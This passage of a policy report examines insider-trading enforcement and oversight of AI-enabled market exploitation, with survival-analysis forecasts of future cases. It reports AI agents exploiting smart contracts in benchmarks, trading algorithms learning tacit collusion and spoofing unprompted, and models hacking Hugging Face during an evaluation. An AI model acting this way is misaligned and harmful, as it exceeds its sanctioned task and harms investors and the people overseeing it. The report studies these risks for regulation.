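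A rival explanation is that governments pass these laws when something is already going wrong. Bhattacharya and Daouk found some support for it, because countries were more likely to pass and enforce insider trading laws as corruption increased. To address this, they jointly estimated three equations, for the cost of equity, the law and its enforcement, and the result held. But their controls for corruption and the quality of government are broad country ratings, which may miss a local scandal that both frightened investors and prompted the law.

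Hail and colleagues' finding that new regulation predicts later scandals also has several possible explanations. Kane's would be that firms respond to a rule by finding riskier ways around it. But a new rule can also force companies to disclose what they used to hide and give journalists a clear standard to judge them by, so more scandals come to light even if conduct stays the same. Legislators may also see trouble coming and act just before it becomes public. The study's evidence can't separate these explanations. The distinction matters because a rule can reduce abuse while making what remains easier to find, as the new reporting duty for option awards did.

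Durnev and Nain found more direct evidence of avoidance, in a study that Bhattacharya and Daouk summarise. Where controlling shareholders could easily take wealth from their companies, restrictions on insider trading went along with less transparent earnings. Durnev and Nain think these shareholders had switched to other ways of taking the money.

### When enforcement weakens

Enforcers can also lose ground. Judges threw out or overturned most of the best-known crypto charges, and Panuwat's verdict could still be overturned. Peizer was convicted, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2026, and in March the judge dismissed the criminal case, according to his lawyers at King & Spalding (2026). Singh reported that the SEC moved to drop its own suit in August. No court rejected the theory behind the prosecution, so prosecutors can still use it, but the case that was supposed to warn executives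 about trading plans ended with no conviction in place.

The number of SEC cases has also fallen. The SEC brought 583 actions in fiscal 2024, a 10-year low, according to Debevoise's *SEC's Enforcement Division Issues 2025 Report That Shuns Knuckleballs* (2026). It brought 456 in fiscal 2025, the fewest in at least 20 years (Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, 2026). Stand-alone actions, which exclude follow-ups to other cases and suits over late filings, fell by 30 percent to 303, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026).

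The change was more abrupt than the annual figure shows. The SEC filed more than half of the year's actions before the new administration took office on January 20, 2025, according to the law firm Foley (2026). That is more than two a day for the first 111 days of the fiscal year and fewer than one a day for the other 254. The SEC may have rushed out some of the early cases before the handover, which would exaggerate the drop. But the numbers stayed low in the first half of fiscal 2026, when the SEC began only five actions against public companies and their subsidiaries, the fewest for any first half in at least 16 years, according to Wealth Professional's *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* (2026).

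In its defence, the SEC says the number of cases is a poor measure of effective enforcement. Covington's *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (2026) reports that the agency says it is concentrating on fraud that directly harms investors, and that its then acting enforcement director named insider trading among the "core types of cases". The defence is reasonable up to a point, because suits over late filings add to the total without catching insider traders. Cases against insiders may therefore have fallen much less than the total. The amount of money ordered is no better as a measure. The SEC reported a record $17.9 billion in orders for fiscal 2025, but $14.9 billion of it came from one old Ponzi scheme.

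Staff numbers have fallen as well. The SEC had about 5,000 employees in late 2024 and about 4,200 by the middle of 2025. The CFTC shrank from about 700 employees to about 550 over fiscal 2025. Its enforcement actions had already dropped from 96 in fiscal 2023 to 58 in fiscal 2024. The CFTC still brought its first insider trading cases over event contracts in 2026, with considerable help from the exchanges and federal prosecutors. A smaller agency can evidently still bring a prominent case quickly, but it will find it harder to keep bringing the routine cases that give an ordinary insider a real chance of getting caught.

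Bhattacharya and Daouk's enforcement score can't reflect any of this, because it stays at 100 percent forever after a country's first prosecution. Court records will also be slow to reflect it. The SEC takes roughly two years from opening an investigation to filing a case, so if fewer investigations began in 2025, the drop in insider trading cases would appear mostly in the counts for 2027 and later.

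## What oversight of AI-enabled exploitation exists so far?

Oversight of AI-enabled exploitation still consists mostly of warnings from regulators in several countries. Older laws cover much of the conduct, but as of December 2026 no authority has shown that it can deter this kind of abuse. It is also unclear whom prosecutors could charge if an AI system manipulated a market without anyone telling it to.

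AI-enabled exploitation means using AI systems to profit from market abuse, fraud or security flaws. It also covers the same conduct by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little or no human help, when nobody instructed it to do so. (An AI company's employee who bets on its product launches is an ordinary insider trader.) The law treats three forms of it differently:

- **Old offences with AI tools.** A person commits fraud, manipulation or hacking and uses AI to do it faster or more convincingly.
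- **Automated theft from software.** A person sends AI agents to find flaws in financial programs and take the money.
- **Uninstructed harm.** An AI system damages a market while pursuing a goal such as profit, although nobody told it to break a rule.

### Old offences with AI tools

Deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI, help swindlers impersonate people more convincingly. In October 2024 Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people over an alleged scheme to lure victims into fake crypto investments, partly through deepfake video calls. The victims lost about $46 million. The police could act under existing law because posing as someone else to take a person's money has long been fraud.

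A fake can also move a whole market. In May 2023 an image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made by an AI image generator, spread on social media, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator, describes a much larger swing in April 2025, when an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7 percent to a gain of 3.4 percent, then fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM attributes the swing partly to trading programs that reacted to the post together. That is plausible, but human traders also saw the post, and nobody has shown that AI produced it.

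A manipulator can target the news that trading programs read instead of placing misleading orders. The AFM warned that one well-placed fake report could in theory set off hundreds of algorithms within seconds. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation probably covers this, since it bans manipulation by "any other behaviour" that sends false signals about prices, but the AFM thinks regulators may have to reinterpret the clause.

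Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan professor, expects people who already manipulate markets to adopt the newest tools, according to Risk.net's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*. Because these people intend to deceive, they can be held liable if investigators can find them.

Some of the most prominent American cases that mention AI concern lies about the technology, so they give little guidance on how enforcers would handle fraud committed with it. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that AI completed purchases that human workers were in fact making. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* points out that the SEC has sued technology companies over lies of this kind for years.

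### Automated theft from software

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money without staff. Their code is often public, and a flaw in it can let a stranger withdraw other people's funds. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million this way from Balancer, a crypto trading application. Smart contracts are a convenient place to measure how much AI agents could steal, because the money each flaw exposes can be counted in dollars.

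Xiao, Killian and colleagues published the best-known test in December 2025, in a project with the AI company Anthropic. They collected 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and recreated each one on a private copy of its blockchain. An AI agent had an hour to find the flaw and write a program that took the money, and it could try each contract eight times. Between them, ten models exploited 207 contracts, or 51 percent, and took $550 million in simulated funds.

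The models may have read about some of these thefts in their training data, so the team looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of them, or 56 percent, up from 2 percent for agents a year earlier. They took up to $4.6 million in simulation. The simulated takings doubled about every 1.3 months, but that rate is fragile because two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the money. The rise in the success rate is stronger evidence that the agents improved.

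The last part of the test came closest to real crime. In October 2025 the team ran agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Two agents each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running the cheaper agent, GPT-5, on every contract cost $3,476, so the result for each contract scanned was

$3,694 ÷ 2,849 − $3,476 ÷ 2,849 = $1.30 − $1.22 = $0.08

Halving the cost of running the model would raise the profit from eight cents to about 69 cents. A real thief would face competition. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, an unknown attacker used it to take about $1,000.

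Later models have done better on a similar test. In February 2026 OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, which uses 120 flaws from 40 security audits. On the part that tests whether agents can carry out attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72 percent, against 32 percent for GPT-5, a model about six months older. Both models are now out of date, so these scores probably understate what agents can do today.

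A person who sends an AI agent to rob a smart contract intends the result, so using AI raises no new question about guilt. It is still unsettled whether taking money through a program's own rules is fraud if the taker made no false statement. The wire fraud charges against Avraham Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers failed over this issue.

Prosecutors can also use computer crime law. In July 2023 the Justice Department charged Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, over an attack a year earlier that took about $9 million from a crypto exchange run on smart contracts. The department called it the first criminal case over an attack on such an exchange's smart contract. Ahmed pleaded guilty to computer fraud that December, so the charge never went before a jury. He had also fed the exchange false price data, which not every theft requires.

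Prosecutors first charged a person with this kind of theft in 2023. They don't appear to have brought a case in which an AI agent carried out the theft. Thefts by agents may already have happened unnoticed, because a blockchain record doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the attack.

Agents could also steal a few thousand dollars from each of many contracts without any single theft justifying a criminal investigation. The average find in the Anthropic test was worth $1,847, while Nathaniel Chastain made about $57,000 before prosecutors charged him.

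### Algorithms that learn not to compete

An algorithm can cost other traders money without breaking into any system. Many trading programs now use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour the ones that score well. The worry is that several such programs in one market could learn that competing hard with each other is unprofitable.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used a simulated market to study collusion among trading algorithms. In each round, a few speculators received private information about an asset's value and chose how much to trade. The price then responded to all orders, including some random ones. The researchers first worked out in theory when such speculators could collude, then replaced them with algorithms that used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning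 that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns.

Suppose two speculators know that a $10 share is really worth $11. If both buy as much as they can, the price reaches $11 almost at once and neither earns much. If both buy a little at a time, the price stays low for longer and both earn more. Human traders would normally have to agree to hold back like this. The algorithms ended up doing so without any agreement or communication. As a result, their profits stayed above the competitive level and prices became less informative.

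Dou and colleagues found two causes. One arose when there was little random trading and most other investors ignored information about the asset, so an algorithm could tell from the price whether a rival was trading too aggressively. The algorithms learned to punish this by trading aggressively for a while themselves, which made it unprofitable for any of them to trade more aggressively than the rest.

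Under other conditions, the cause was a bias in the way the algorithms learned. Suppose heavy trading earns 6 on average and cautious trading earns 5. If an algorithm's first heavy trade earns only 1, it lowers its estimate for heavy trading and stops trying it, so it never corrects the mistake. If the first heavy trade is lucky, the algorithm keeps trading heavily and its estimate settles near 6. Because only bad luck leaves a lasting error, the algorithms drift towards caution. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this "artificial stupidity" and reports that it persists even in efficient markets.

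Other simulations found similar results. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong found that competing dealers using a more advanced form of reinforcement learning also charged more than the competitive level. The survey describes simulated auctions by Agrawal and colleagues in which the sellers were agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These agents colluded more when they could talk to each other, and some models were more prone to collude than others.

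The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025) describes a trading model that learned in a simulation to manipulate prices, buying heavily to push them up and selling heavily to push them down, although its developer had not programmed it to. It didn't do this when its trades had no effect on the simulated prices.

*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reports that researchers disagree about whether algorithms collude naturally. One objection is that high profits in these experiments come from crude algorithms that explore too little, as in the example of the unlucky first trade. Trading firms may use better algorithms. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) therefore distinguishes high profits from collusion and checks whether the algorithms have learned punishing responses.

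Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the researchers themselves deny any agreement or intent. He is right about the word's ordinary meaning, and American competition law also generally requires an agreement. But investors who trade at worse prices lose the same amount whatever the conduct is called.

The best field evidence on algorithmic collusion comes from outside the financial markets. Stephanie Assad and other economists studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had adopted the software. No comparable study has established that learning algorithms collude in a real securities market.

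### Why intent is the problem

Most serious market abuse offences in the United States require scienter, a guilty state of mind. Scienter usually means an intent to deceive or manipulate, although recklessness is enough under some rules, including Rule 180.1. The old test for futures manipulation and the ban on spoofing both require intent.

The AFM gives the example of a self-learning algorithm with the goal of selling at a good price. It might learn to push the price up before selling by placing buy orders and cancelling them before they are filled. Its order record would look like Michael Coscia's, but prosecutors in his case could point to the person who had wanted the program to work that way. The self-learning algorithm's managers would have wanted only a good price, and they might not know how the algorithm got it.

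Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, writes in the series *Agentic AI and securities law* that manipulation law assumes "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". Charging the company instead of its staff doesn't solve the problem, because a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* considers a small trading firm whose AI agent trades when the human traders are away. In this example, it's possible that no employee had wrongful intent.

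AI agents have already broken into another company's systems without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace scienter (intent or knowledge of wrongdoing) if something similar happened in a market with no person behind it.

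Some rules apply regardless of intent, which narrows the gap in oversight. In August 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage Knight Capital placed about $7 billion of orders in less than an hour, and the firm lost $460 million. The program didn't use AI, and nobody intended the orders. In October 2013, 14 months later, the SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls under a rule on brokers' access to markets. A broker that lost control of an AI agent could face the same charge.

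A rule on controls is less useful against algorithms that stop competing with each other, because their orders may be of a normal size and each firm's controls may work as designed.

Managers also become easier to charge once they know what their algorithm is doing. If an exchange warns a fund about its algorithm's cancelled orders and the fund keeps running the algorithm, prosecutors could argue that the managers now intend the result.

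EU law requires less proof. Regulators can fine a firm for manipulation without proving it meant to mislead anyone, because the ban depends largely on whether the firm's orders gave false signals. The EU's rules on criminal penalties do require intent.

### What regulators have done so far

The table sorts the main measures by the stage they have reached. None of them has reached working enforcement.

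| Measure | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital fine, for weak controls on a program without AI | October 2013 | Case |
| Hong Kong arrests over deepfake investment fraud | October 2024 | Case |
| CFTC staff advisory that existing rules apply to AI | December 2024 | Warning |
| IOSCO report on AI in capital markets | 2025 | Warning |
| IMF staff note on AI in securities markets | December 2025 | Warning |
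| AFM notice on controls for algorithmic trading | April 1, 2026 | Guidance on an existing rule |
| AFM report on AI in capital markets | April 13, 2026 | Warning |
| House Democrats' letter to the SEC | June 2026 | Warning |
| CFTC rules on AI in trading and advice | Not yet proposed | Warning |
| EU AI Act | In stages from 2025 | Rule, but not aimed at market abuse |

*Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025) is a technical note from the International Monetary Fund that lists collusion among the risks of AI and recommends ways to supervise it. The note is not binding, and the Fund does not present it as its official view. It reports that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found in 2025 that financial firms were using generative AI mainly for internal work such as automating tasks.

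In its report, the AFM warns that algorithms can learn both spoofing and tacit collusion without anyone intending it, though it says fully autonomous AI trading agents are not yet widespread. In a notice on April 1, the AFM told investment firms to build the EU securities regulator's expectations on algorithmic trading into their risk management, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026).

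Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says it will rely on its existing frameworks, not detailed new rules, so that firms can adapt as technology and markets change. It plans to hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing by their firms' AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). On November 24, 2026, the FCA published a page on its approach to AI agents, Regulation Tomorrow reports.

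CFTC rules require futures exchanges to run automated surveillance that can detect abusive trading. In August 2025, the agency announced that it would adopt surveillance software from the exchange company Nasdaq. The SEC set up a task force the same month to bring AI into its own work, including risk assessments, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). Better tools could raise the detection rate, but neither agency has published evidence that its tools have done so. The CFTC may also write new rules. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has said that trading and advice algorithms will need guardrails, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

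Retail trading by AI agents has moved faster than the rules. In the late spring of 2026, the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that seven House Democrats wrote to the SEC less than a month later, on June 23. In the letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), they asked 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. They asked, among other things, whether the SEC had approved the service, what limits it required on orders and funding, and whether agents with similar training might all trade the same way at once.

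The hardest question is who is responsible for what an AI agent does in a customer's brokerage account. The broker provides the account, an AI company provides the agent, and the customer connects them. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy (Atkins, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*), but it is unclear which of the three has deployed the agent. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the legal definition of a broker is broad, and it is unsettled how the definition applies to firms that let customers' software place orders.

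The SEC had not publicly answered the letter by August 13, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The post attributes this to the signatories being in the minority party, which can't compel a reply. That will change when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because the Democrats won the November midterm elections. The SEC also scheduled a public roundtable on "Super Intelligence" for November 9, according to AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026).

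The EU AI Act is binding, but it mostly regulates things other than AI-enabled exploitation. It came into force in August 2024, and its bans on a few uses of AI applied from February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. The strictest duties, for high-risk uses, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The delay matters little for markets, because the high-risk uses include credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not trading. The duties on developers are more relevant, because the makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that their models help people carry out cyberattacks.

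### Proposals for closing the gap

The AFM proposes that every agent able to place, change or cancel an order should have a person or company on record as its sponsor. If an agent creates another agent, the new one would inherit its legal status. The record would help investigators find someone to question, but it wouldn't prove the sponsor's intent, and the AFM acknowledges that several parties may share control of an agent. The rule would also be hard to enforce on offshore platforms and on blockchains, where nobody checks who is trading.

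The AFM also wants firms to record each version of a model, its retraining, changes to its goals and every human intervention. These records would make it easier to show that managers knew about a problem and ignored it. But the AFM warns that harmful behaviour can persist despite built-in limits and that later training can weaken those limits, so it also wants regulators to monitor how the models behave in live trading.

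Another approach is to drop the requirement of intent. A 2023 US Senate bill would have made people who deploy AI liable for its conduct unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The standard objection is that agents can do things their developers did not foresee, so careful firms might pay for accidents. The exception for reasonable steps partly addresses this, but courts would have to decide what is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

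A law that judged trades only by their effect on prices, and not by intent, would make it harder to tell a manipulator from an honest trader with a big order, because every large order moves the price. The CFTC lost its case against Don Wilson's firm because the agency could not show that the price the firm had pushed up was artificial.

None of these proposals deals well with algorithms that learn not to compete. The two causes that Dou and colleagues identified call for different remedies. A regulator could make it harder for algorithms to punish rivals by limiting what they can infer about those rivals from prices, but that might also make the market less useful to everyone else. Better algorithms might remove the learning bias, but they might also learn to punish more effectively. The AFM suggests that supervisors look at how models interact as well as at each firm's model, which would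 require data from many firms at once.

Hall thinks Congress should act promptly instead of repeating the "trial-and-error enforcement approach" it allowed with crypto (Hall). Several industry groups told the CFTC to focus on particular harmful uses instead of types of technology. Their advice suits deepfake fraud, where existing law works. It suits harm that an AI causes without being instructed to less well, because legislators have no tested law for it. They also have very few real cases to learn from, so a rule written now might target the wrong conduct. But if they wait for more cases, they run the risk Robertson described, that the industry will grow strong enough to block a rule.

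## How can past delays be turned into a forecast for AI?

Past delays can help forecast when enforcers will reach each stage of dealing with AI-enabled exploitation, but averaging them is misleading because an average leaves out the delays that haven't ended. For insider trading laws, this makes enforcement look about twice as fast as it was. With that error corrected, a first charge over a theft carried out by an AI agent looks slightly more likely than not by the end of 2028, and working enforcement looks unlikely even by the end of 2036.

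### Starting from similar cases

Reference class forecasting starts with how similar past cases turned out, then adjusts for what is unusual about the new one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a committee in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they needed about two years, but they took eight. After they guessed, one member recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

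An average of completed projects would have left out the teams that never finished, which were an important part of that record. Forecasts of enforcement have the same problem, because some markets and countries have not yet had a first case.

### Counting the countries that are still waiting

The largest set of comparable delays comes from Bhattacharya and Daouk's survey of insider trading laws. Levine and colleagues list the year each country passed its law and the year it first prosecuted someone. Of the 83 countries they list with a law, 37 had prosecuted someone, after a median of five years and a mean of seven.

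The other 46 countries had prosecuted nobody when observation stopped, and Mexico had by then gone 24 years without a prosecution. These cases are censored, meaning that only a minimum delay is known. A forecaster who left them out would expect half of all countries to prosecute somebody within five years of passing a law, but would be ignoring many of the longest waits. Inventing end dates for the censored cases would be guesswork.

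Statisticians get around this with the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For a given year, it is d/n, where n is the number of countries with no prosecution at the start of the year and d is the number that bring their first one that year. Each censored country counts towards n only for the years in which it was observed.

To be still waiting after five years, a country must get through each of the five years without a prosecution. The Kaplan-Meier estimate therefore multiplies the yearly chances of getting through:

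S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every year up to t in which an event happened

S(t) is the estimated share of countries still waiting after t years. The table assumes that observation ended in 1999, the latest year in the list. Cyprus and Paraguay passed their laws that year, which leaves 81 countries at the start.

| Years since the law | Still waiting (n) | First prosecutions (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
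|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 4 | 0.951 | 95% |
| 2 | 76 | 3 | 0.961 | 91% |
| 3 | 72 | 3 | 0.958 | 88% |
| 4 | 62 | 5 | 0.919 | 80% |
| 5 | 52 | 7 | 0.865 | 70% |
| 6 | 43 | 1 | 0.977 | 68% |
| 7 | 35 | 1 | 0.971 | 66% |
| 8 | 32 | 3 | 0.906 | 60% |
| 9 | 28 | 2 | 0.929 | 56% |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.900 | 50% |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.917 | 46% |
| 15 | 9 | 2 | 0.778 | 36% |

Four of the 81 countries prosecuted someone in year one, so 95 percent were still waiting. In year two, 96 percent of the remaining countries prosecuted no one, which gives 91 percent still waiting after two years (0.951 × 0.961). The number waiting falls from 72 in year three to 62 in year four because three countries prosecuted someone and seven others had passed their laws only three years before the data end.

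After five years, an estimated 30 percent of countries had prosecuted someone, compared with the half that the simple median suggests. The estimated share that had not prosecuted anyone was still slightly above 50 percent after ten years and first fell below it in year 12, so the median wait is 12 years instead of five.

The median delay is 10 years if the survey ended in 1998 and 15 if it ended in 2002. The end date is unclear because Bhattacharya and Daouk describe the situation at the end of 1998, but their list includes a prosecution in Oman in 1999, and Levine and colleagues treat the data as running to 2002.

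The countries' waits add up to 599 years, during which 37 first prosecutions took place, or roughly a 6 percent chance per country each year. If that rate stayed constant, half the countries would prosecute somebody within about 11 years, close to the Kaplan-Meier result.

The rate varied somewhat, rising to 13 percent in year five and averaging about 6 percent from year six to year ten. Of the 37 first prosecutions, 27 came after the law's third year, which fits poorly with Bhattacharya and Daouk's assumption that an unenforced law loses almost all its credibility by then. Levine and colleagues fitted a hazard model that allows the rate to rise or fall over time and found that a country's record of innovation did not predict when it would start to enforce its law.

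The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that countries which drop out of observation would have behaved like those that stayed. That may be too optimistic for countries that passed laws late. Bhattacharya and Daouk note that bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund were asking or advising countries to adopt securities laws. A government that passes a law mainly to satisfy a lender may have little intention of enforcing it, so the true waits could be longer than the method estimates.

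### Famous cases, uncertain starts and copied laws

Researchers know most about large, well-run markets, and those markets enforce their laws sooner. Fernandes and Ferreira studied 48 countries and give the year of the first prosecution for 35 of them. Matching their data to the years of the laws leaves 47 countries, because the list of laws has no entry for Taiwan. Of these, 34 (72 percent) had prosecuted someone, compared with 45 percent of all 83 countries. The Kaplan-Meier median is eight years for the 47 countries and 12 for all 83. The simple median is five years for both groups, so it doesn't show the difference.

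The dozen episodes compared earlier have a more severe version of this problem, because every one of them ended in a case.

Uncertain starting dates can change a delay even more. If the American ban dates from 1934, the United States has the longest completed wait in the list, 27 years, but if it dates from 1961, there was no wait. The best remedy is to calculate the forecast from both the earliest and latest plausible starts and report the range.

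Countries also copy one another. Nine of the first prosecutions in Fernandes and Ferreira's group of countries came in 1996, a few years after the European directive on insider trading. Gevurtz suggests that some governments may have imitated the United States. Levine and colleagues repeated their tests without the EU countries that first enforced their laws in the 1990s, in case joining the European Union had affected the results.

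When countries copy one another, a forecast based on their past delays is less certain than it looks. If the 83 countries acted independently, the 95 percent range for the share still waiting after ten years would be 36 to 64 percent. If they provide only as much information as half that many independent countries, the range widens to 31 to 69 percent. Copying also means that one prominent AI case could lead to others.

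### Choosing a reference class for AI

The survey data measure how long a typical country takes to use a new law. For AI, we want to forecast when the first case will be brought in any country, which should happen much sooner. A better comparison is with the eight earlier episodes in which a usable rule already existed: futures trading on an employer's secrets, fixed baseball games, fixed college basketball games, the cricket scandal, American sports betting since 2018, insider trading in crypto, fake volume in crypto, and insider trading on prediction markets.

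Counting from the first known abuse, those eight waits add up to about 20 years, which gives a rate of 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4 a year. Counting from the earliest plausible start, they add up to about 41 years, a rate of about 0.19. If the rate λ stays constant, the chance of a first case within t years is

1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>

| Reference class | Chance each year | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 |
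|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 countries, from law to first prosecution | 6% | 12% | 27% | 46% |
| Eight episodes, longest plausible waits | 18% | 32% | 62% | 85% |
| Eight episodes, shortest waits | 33% | 55% | 87% | 98% |

The estimate for 2028 ranges from 12 to 55 percent depending on the reference class, and no later adjustment is likely to change it as much. The eight episodes are the closer match, but their rates are too high because all eight ended in a case. A sensible starting point is within their range but below the top.

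There doesn't appear to be a published forecast, or a question on a forecasting platform, about the first case against an AI agent's user or the first rule on AI agents in trading. Evidence on how well prediction markets forecast other events is still useful here. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, separated two things that a single price mixes together: whether an event will happen, and when. In their notation,

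F(d) = π × G(d)

where F(d) is the chance that the event happens by date d, π is the chance that it happens by the last date on offer, and G(d) is the chance that it comes by d if it comes at all. A week before the American strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, Polymarket traders gave a strike a 20 percent chance by February 28 and a 75 percent chance by December 31. They were fairly confident that there would be a strike, but put the chance that it would come that soon at only 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or 27 percent.

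Fan and colleagues grouped 1,551 prediction-market contracts on geopolitical conflicts into 338 sets, each covering one question with different deadlines. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. The study compared the prices with a crude benchmark that took the market's overall probability and gave every remaining day the same chance. The prices were about 9 percent better on timing, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the true improvement could be zero. Traders with money at stake were barely better at timing than a constant rate, which is a good argument for using one here.

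The day before each event was first reported, prices correctly predicted 56 percent of the unscheduled geopolitical events but all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. Criminal charges resemble the unscheduled events because prosecutors usually keep them secret until they announce them. New rules are more like the central-bank decisions because regulators normally publish a proposal first and a start date later. Forecasts of rules should improve a great deal after a formal proposal.

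### The forecast, stage by stage

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates, made in December 2026. They cover the three kinds of AI-enabled exploitation described earlier: old offences that people commit with AI tools, theft from financial software by AI agents, and harm that an AI system causes without instructions. Each range allows for reasonable disagreement over the reference class and the adjustments, and is not a statistical confidence interval.

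| Stage and conduct | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First case** | | | |
| Old offences with AI tools | Already reached | Already reached | Already reached |
| Theft by an AI agent | 45–70% | 75–92% | 90–98% |
| Uninstructed harm | 15–35% | 40–65% | 70–90% |
| **Specific rule** | | | |
| AI agents or learning algorithms in trading | 15–35% | 55–80% | 80–95% |
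| **Working enforcement** | | | |
| Old offences with AI tools | 1–4% | 5–12% | 12–30% |
| Theft by an AI agent | 1–3% | 3–10% | 10–25% |
| Uninstructed harm | Under 1% | 1–5% | 5–15% |

The Hong Kong arrests of October 2024 over deepfake investment fraud already count as the first case under old offences, if a publicly announced arrest is treated as a formal step. A stricter definition would require a charge or conviction, but fraud law plainly covers the conduct, so the difference is small.

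The first case is a public charge against a person for using an AI agent to steal money from a financial program, in which the authorities say that an agent carried out the theft. The starting range for its probability is 32 to 55 percent by the end of 2028. The probability is raised by three factors: AI agents can already carry out such thefts in tests, crypto thefts have often led to charges within about a year, and computer crime law avoids some of the problems that defeated the wire fraud cases. It is lowered by the possibility that prosecutors will charge a thief without discovering or mentioning the agent.

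The first case is **uninstructed harm**. Here the event is any formal sanction over market harm by an AI agent or learning algorithm that nobody told to break a rule. A fine for weak controls, like the one against Knight Capital, would count. The starting rate has to be lower because an incident that investigators can prove must occur before a sanction can follow. Suppose the chance of both by the end of 2036 is 80 percent. A constant rate then gives 28 percent by the end of 2028 and 55 percent by the end of 2031, near the middle of the ranges in the table. An American fraud or manipulation charge that requires proof of intent is much less likely, perhaps 5 to 15 percent by the end of 2031.

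**Specific rule.** The event is a binding rule in force in the United States, the EU or Britain that sets duties for AI agents or learning algorithms in trading. For the other two kinds of conduct, existing fraud and computer crime laws cover most of it, so the rule stage has zero length.

The CFTC's chairman has said that trading algorithms will need guardrails, but the agency has proposed nothing. An American rule typically takes 18 to 24 months, so one proposed in mid-2027 would be ready between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029. Europe is usually slower. The EU's market abuse rules for crypto took effect more than four years after the Commission proposed them. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also took more than four years, from the Act's first proposal in April 2021 to August 2025. At that pace, an EU rule proposed soon could realistically take effect in 2031. Britain's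 FCA says it prefers its existing rules, so for now a new rule would have to come from the US or the EU.

Enforcers reached working enforcement in two of the eight earlier episodes from financial markets, those in American and British shares. Across all eight, the time from the first case to either working enforcement or the present adds up to about 112 years. Two successes in 112 years is a rate of 1.8 percent a year, which gives a chance of working enforcement of about 9 percent over five years and 16 percent over ten.

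That rate is based on only two successes, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It may also be too low, because nobody has tried to measure the effect in most of the other markets. Given this uncertainty, the range for old offences reaches 30 percent by the end of 2036. The range for theft is lower because no first case is known, and the range for uninstructed harm is lower still because the law is unsettled.

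### Does the comparison with past markets hold?

AI is changing faster than earlier markets did. On one test of attacks on smart contracts, OpenAI's models more than doubled their success rate in about six months. At that pace, an American regulator would see three or four such increases while writing a rule.

More capable agents should produce more thefts, and so an earlier first case. If agents keep improving at this pace and criminals adopt them quickly, the estimated chance of a first theft case by the end of 2028 should rise to about 80 percent. But the estimated chance of working enforcement against theft by the end of 2036 would fall to roughly 5 to 15 percent, because each new method may need new evidence and new surveillance.

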